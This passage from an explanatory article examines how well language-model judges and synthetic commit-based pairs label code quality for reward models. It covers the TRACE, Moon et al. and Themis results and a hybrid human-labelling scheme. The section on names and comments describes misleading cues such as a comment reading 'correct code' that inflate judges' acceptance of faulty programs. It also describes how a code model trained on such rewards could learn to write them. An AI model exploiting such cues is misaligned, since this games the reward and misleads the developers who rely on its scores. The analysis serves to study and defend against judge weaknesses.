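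- coding answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous chatbots.

Each judge saw every pair twice, with the two answers in opposite orders. Mittal and colleagues left pairs out of their main accuracy figure if the judge's verdict changed with the order. By this measure, the best judges were 6 to 18 percentage points better than guessing. Mittal and colleagues also report a second accuracy figure, which counts changed verdicts as wrong. Dividing the second figure by the main one gives the share of pairs with a stable verdict. The last column of the table shows the accuracy if a coin toss decided the other pairs.

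| Kind of work | Judge | Accuracy on stable verdicts | Share of stable verdicts | Accuracy on all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.1% | 82% | 64.8% |
| Edits | Skywork Critic | 56.1% | 57% | 53.5% |
| Chat | Atla Selene 1 | 67.4% | 36% | 56.3% |
| Chat | GPT-5 mini | 65.6% | 88% | 63.7% |

Atla Selene 1 has the highest accuracy on chat only because the calculation excludes almost two-thirds of the pairs. GPT-5 mini would be more useful to a developer who needs a label for every pair. No judge did much better than chance on edits.

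Mittal and colleagues also asked three engineers to judge 30 examples of each kind. The engineers' majority matched the original user on 83.3% of completions (95% interval about 66% to 93%), 66.7% of edits (49% to 81%) and 70.0% of chat answers (52% to 83%). The intervals are wide because each is based on only 30 examples. The engineers probably predict users' choices better than the best model judges do on completions, but on edits and chat the difference could easily be due to chance.

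A judge also can't be expected to agree with the user every time, since experienced engineers disagreed with the user in a third of the edit cases.

Newer models were not consistently better. GPT-5 gave an unstable or invalid verdict on about 14% of completions, 24% of edits and 17% of chat pairs, and its stable verdicts were no more accurate overall than those of the smaller GPT-5 mini. Models specially trained as judges were not consistently better either. One of them, Skywork Critic, scores 93.3% on RewardBench, but its stable verdicts were only 61.9% to 63.3% accurate for chat and completions. GPT-5's several successors may do better, but a developer should test them on its own users' choices instead of relying on a general benchmark.

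### Comparing what users and judges weigh

TRACE also estimates why a judge and a user disagree. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads small batches of pairs and describes how the two answers differ. Separately, the three engineers write down the reasons for their own choices.
2. A language model merges both lists into criteria, such as clarity or error handling.
3. GPT-5.1 scores every pair on each criterion as −1 if the first answer meets it better, 1 if the second does, and 0 if they are equal. It scores each pair in both orders, and a score that depends on the order becomes 0.
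4. One logistic regression predicts the users' choices from these scores, and a separate one predicts each judge's choices. The fitted weights show how strongly each criterion affects the choice.

In one example, two completions start a function that analyses stock prices. The first handles every day in a single loop, while the second sets the first day's result separately and starts the loop on the next day. GPT-5.1 scored the second higher on clarity and the first higher on functional fit. The user chose the second, but five of the eight judges with stable verdicts chose the first.

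Different weights can produce such a split. Under the earlier formula for the two export patches, a user who weights clarity at 0.8 and functional fit at 0.3 would choose the second completion 62% of the time, while a judge with weights of 0.2 and 0.9 would choose it 33% of the time.

Mittal and colleagues found eight criteria on which the judges' combined weights differed significantly from the users'. Judges gave too little weight to clarity in both completions and edits, and too much to functional fit in completions. In chat, they overvalued explanations of the code and undervalued details specific to the user's problem.

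The number of gaps is less certain than it looks. Mittal and colleagues test individual judges by checking whether the interval for a judge's weight excludes the users' weight, but the users' weight is itself an estimate from about 500 choices. GPT-5.1 scored the criteria, so a "preference for clarity" means a preference for what GPT-5.1 scored as clear. Even so, the results suggest that judges' errors follow patterns, and a reward model trained on their labels will learn those patterns.

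### Names, comments and unused functions

Judges also respond to features that don't affect what a program does. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested six models from 2024 and early 2025 on solutions to beginners' programming contests. They took 200 correct and 200 faulty programs in each of five languages, removed the comments and asked each judge whether the program was correct. They then changed only the surface of each program and asked again. The table shows GPT-4o's results for Python.

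| Change to the program | Correct programs accepted | Faulty programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% |
| Comment with the words "correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% |
| Comment suggesting an expert author | 84.6% | 39.2% |
| Comment suggesting a beginner | 79.6% | 29.0% |
| Comments describing a different task | 60.5% | 17.5% |
| Random 24-letter variable names | 87.3% | 44.6% |
| One unused function | 77.7% | 32.8% |

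Most surprisingly, Gemini 2.0 Flash also accepted more programs when their variables had random names, even names of only two letters, though people find random names harder to read. Adding one unused function had no consistent effect, but adding eight raised the share of faulty Python programs that Gemini accepted from 37% to 53%.

Moon and colleagues tested single programs, and comparing two programs removes part of the problem. Suppose a judge picks the program it accepts and tosses a coin if it accepts both or neither. The correct program then wins with probability

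1/2 + (share of correct programs accepted − share of faulty programs accepted) / 2

For GPT-4o, this probability is 73.9% on the unchanged programs. It falls only to 71.6% if both programs contain the comment "correct code", because the comment helps both. It falls to 67.9% if only the faulty program has that comment, and to 55.8% if the correct program also has comments that describe a different task.

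Training a code model on a judge's verdicts is likely to produce one-sided cues. If comments that claim correctness raise the reward, the model will learn to write more of them, just as training on two easy tests produced programs that passed a rater's checks.

Removing comments before asking about correctness is a simple defence. Two judges that Liu, Nguyen and colleagues had trained on code without comments lost about four and six percentage points of accuracy on correctness when the comments were left in. The comments have to stay, though, when the question is about them. Moon and colleagues also asked the judge to write test cases before deciding. This reduced the effect of most cues, but accuracy on the unchanged programs fell from 71.6% to 66.8%. It would be better to run the tests on the programs.

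### Pairs built from changes and revisions

A synthetic pair needs no rater because its label comes from how the pair is built. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues built such pairs in two ways, and both assume that revised code is better than the original.

Their first method starts from commits, the recorded changes to a project's code. A language model reads each change and the programmer's note, explains what changed and discards changes with no clear purpose. It then rewrites the old and new code as two answers, invents a request that both could answer and names the criterion on which the new code is better. The researchers obtained 20,641 pairs from 22,469 Python commits.

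In their second method, a small model (Llama-3-8B) answers a programming request and a larger one (Llama-3-70B) reviews the answer. If the larger model finds a significant fault, it writes a revision, which becomes the preferred answer in the pair. The larger model revised 82.1% of 50,661 answers, which produced 41,595 pairs.

A commit label means that a programmer changed the code, and a review label means that a larger model judged that it could improve the code. Neither proves that the new version is better overall. Suppose a programmer replaces Answer A from the first section, which removes duplicates slowly, with the faster Answer B and notes "speed up unique()". The pair correctly records that B is more efficient, but not that the code now fails when the items are lists. This is a good reason to keep the criterion with the label, as Liu, Nguyen and colleagues do. When they removed the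 criterion from the prompt, one trained judge's accuracy on security fell from 95.2% to 82.6%.

The researchers trained four small models on these pairs to act as judges. Average accuracy on correctness, efficiency and security improved for all four, rising from 68.0% to 77.7% for Mistral Nemo. In one comparison, training on pairs from commits gave higher accuracy on efficiency (79.3% against 70.5%), while training on pairs from reviews gave higher accuracy on correctness (59.8% against 54.5%).

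The improvement on programmers' own preferences was less consistent. On the 145 pairs without conflicting votes from the 2024 study, the versions that write out their reasoning scored as follows:

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo (12B) | 66.2% | 66.9% |
| Gemma-2 (9B) | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 58.6% | 69.0% |
| Mistral (7B) | 58.3% | 66.9% |

The margin of error for each figure is about eight points. The two weaker models seem to have caught up with the others, but no model exceeded 69% with synthetic pairs. On correctness, the trained models reached 57% to 62%, compared with 84.9% for the majority of three developers.

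The choice of reviewer also matters. When the 8B model reviewed its own answers, it found fewer faults, and a judge trained on the resulting pairs averaged 68.2% instead of 75.3%. When the 70B model reviewed its own answers, the judge averaged 73.4%. Both results fit the known tendency of models to favour their own writing.

Model judges are attractive mainly because they are cheap. The researchers estimate that a dollar buys roughly 20,000 comparisons from the trained Mistral Nemo judge, and that one human comparison at the minimum wage costs about 120,000 times as much as one of the judge's.

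### Themis and the direction of a commit

Paul and colleagues used commits on a much larger scale for *Themis*. Their training set has more than 350,000 pairs in eight languages and covers correctness, running time, memory use, readability and security. They searched public GitHub projects for commits that changed a single file and trained a classifier for each criterion to pick out likely examples. They kept a change only if several language models agreed that it had one clear purpose, and a model then wrote a request to go with it. Paul and colleagues also added contest solutions and answers into which they had inserted bugs.

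They trained reward models of six sizes on these pairs and tested them on about 8,900 other pairs. The table compares their largest and smallest with Athene-RM-70B, which had the highest average among the existing reward models they tested. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Criterion | Themis, 32B | Themis, 0.6B | Athene-RM-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 94.3% | 77.0% | 87.7% |
| Running time | 85.0% | 80.0% | 67.1% |
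| Memory use | 95.2% | 86.9% | 77.2% |
| Readability and maintainability | 87.6% | 78.8% | 75.5% |
| Security | 94.6% | 87.7% | 78.3% |

The smallest Themis model beats a model more than a hundred times its size on every criterion except correctness. Training on all five criteria also helped. An 8B model trained only on readability pairs scored 71.1% on readability, while the one trained on all five scored 86.1%.

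The readability result is weaker evidence about human taste. About 91% of the benchmark's readability pairs come from the same kind of commit search as the training data, although from different projects and later years. A model can score well on them by recognising which version came later. Commits of this kind may share changes, such as newer syntax or shorter functions, that identify the later version without making the code easier to read.

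The benchmark's check against human judgment is indirect. Paul and colleagues kept only commits from pull requests that a project had merged and not reversed, so developers had accepted each change. But they didn't compare the two versions for readability, and they may have accepted a change because it did no harm. The 390 Java programmers in the earlier survey barely agreed about readability, so a model that predicts 88% of the benchmark's readability labels is probably predicting something more uniform than programmers' opinions. Asking programmers to judge 100 of these pairs, without telling them which version is newer, would show how closely the labels match their opinions.

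Stronger evidence on correctness comes from outside the benchmark. Paul and colleagues tested the models on pairs altered in ways that mislead judges. The 32B model picked the correct program in 81% to 83% of cases, depending on the language, and the 8B model in 72% to 75%. Athene-RM-70B was right in only 52% to 54%. Tests can confirm the right answer for these pairs, so the results provide no evidence about readability.

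### Sending some pairs to people

A developer can combine these sources, as *CoAct* does, by letting a model label some pairs and sending the rest to people. The simplest rule is to have the model judge each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, keep its verdict if it doesn't change, and send the other pairs to experts.

The TRACE results allow a rough estimate of the gain. For completions, Claude Sonnet 4 gave stable verdicts on 82% of pairs and matched the user on 68.1% of those. Suppose engineers label the remaining 18% and match the user as often as in the small test, 83.3% of the time. The combined labels would then match the user in

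0.816 × 68.1% + 0.184 × 83.3% = 70.9%

of cases, compared with 64.8% for the judge and a coin, and 83.3% for the engineers alone. The developer would pay for 18% of the expert labels and get about a third of the improvement. For edits, with GPT-5 mini as the judge, the same rule would reach only about 57%. The pairs with unstable verdicts may also be harder for engineers, in which case the gain would be smaller.

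This rule helps little because the judge is often wrong even when its verdict is stable. A rule based on a judge's confidence has the same weakness if the judge confidently applies the wrong criteria.

If the judge's errors are random, about five of its labels can replace one from the engineers, at a tiny fraction of the price. By the earlier formula for near-ties, the judge's labels, which are right 65% of the time, are each worth 0.09 of a clean label, and the engineers' labels, which are right 83% of the time, are each worth 0.44. But a judge that undervalues clarity does so on every pair, so those errors are not random.

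Dividing the work by question therefore makes more sense than dividing it by confidence. Tests and measurements can supply the labels for correctness and speed wherever the code runs. User votes can reasonably replace expert judgments when the important differences are visible on the screen, as in a small website or game. Model judges can compare code for familiar security faults, as the best ones did in the 2024 study. Specialists still have to look for vulnerabilities that depend on the rest of the system.

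Experts are hardest to replace where the answer depends on the project. Model judges had the most trouble with edits to existing files, where they gave too little weight to clarity. Commit pairs record that a project once accepted a change, but they can't show whether the same style suits another team. Experts are also needed to judge correctness when the code can't run, and to weigh trade-offs such as whether a faster function justifies an extra dependency.

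A developer can also use expert labels to measure and correct the cheaper ones. If experts label 100 random pairs for each kind of work and agree with the judge on 80%, the margin of error is about eight points. That is enough to tell a useful judge from one that is close to guessing, and the labels would cost about $3,900 per kind of work at the earlier price for three raters. Estimating which criteria the judge misweighs takes more labels, since Mittal and colleagues used about 500 choices per kind and still found that their estimates varied. The developer could then add the expert labels to the training data with a higher weight, or use them to adjust the judge's instructions, and test the result on expert labels held back for that purpose.
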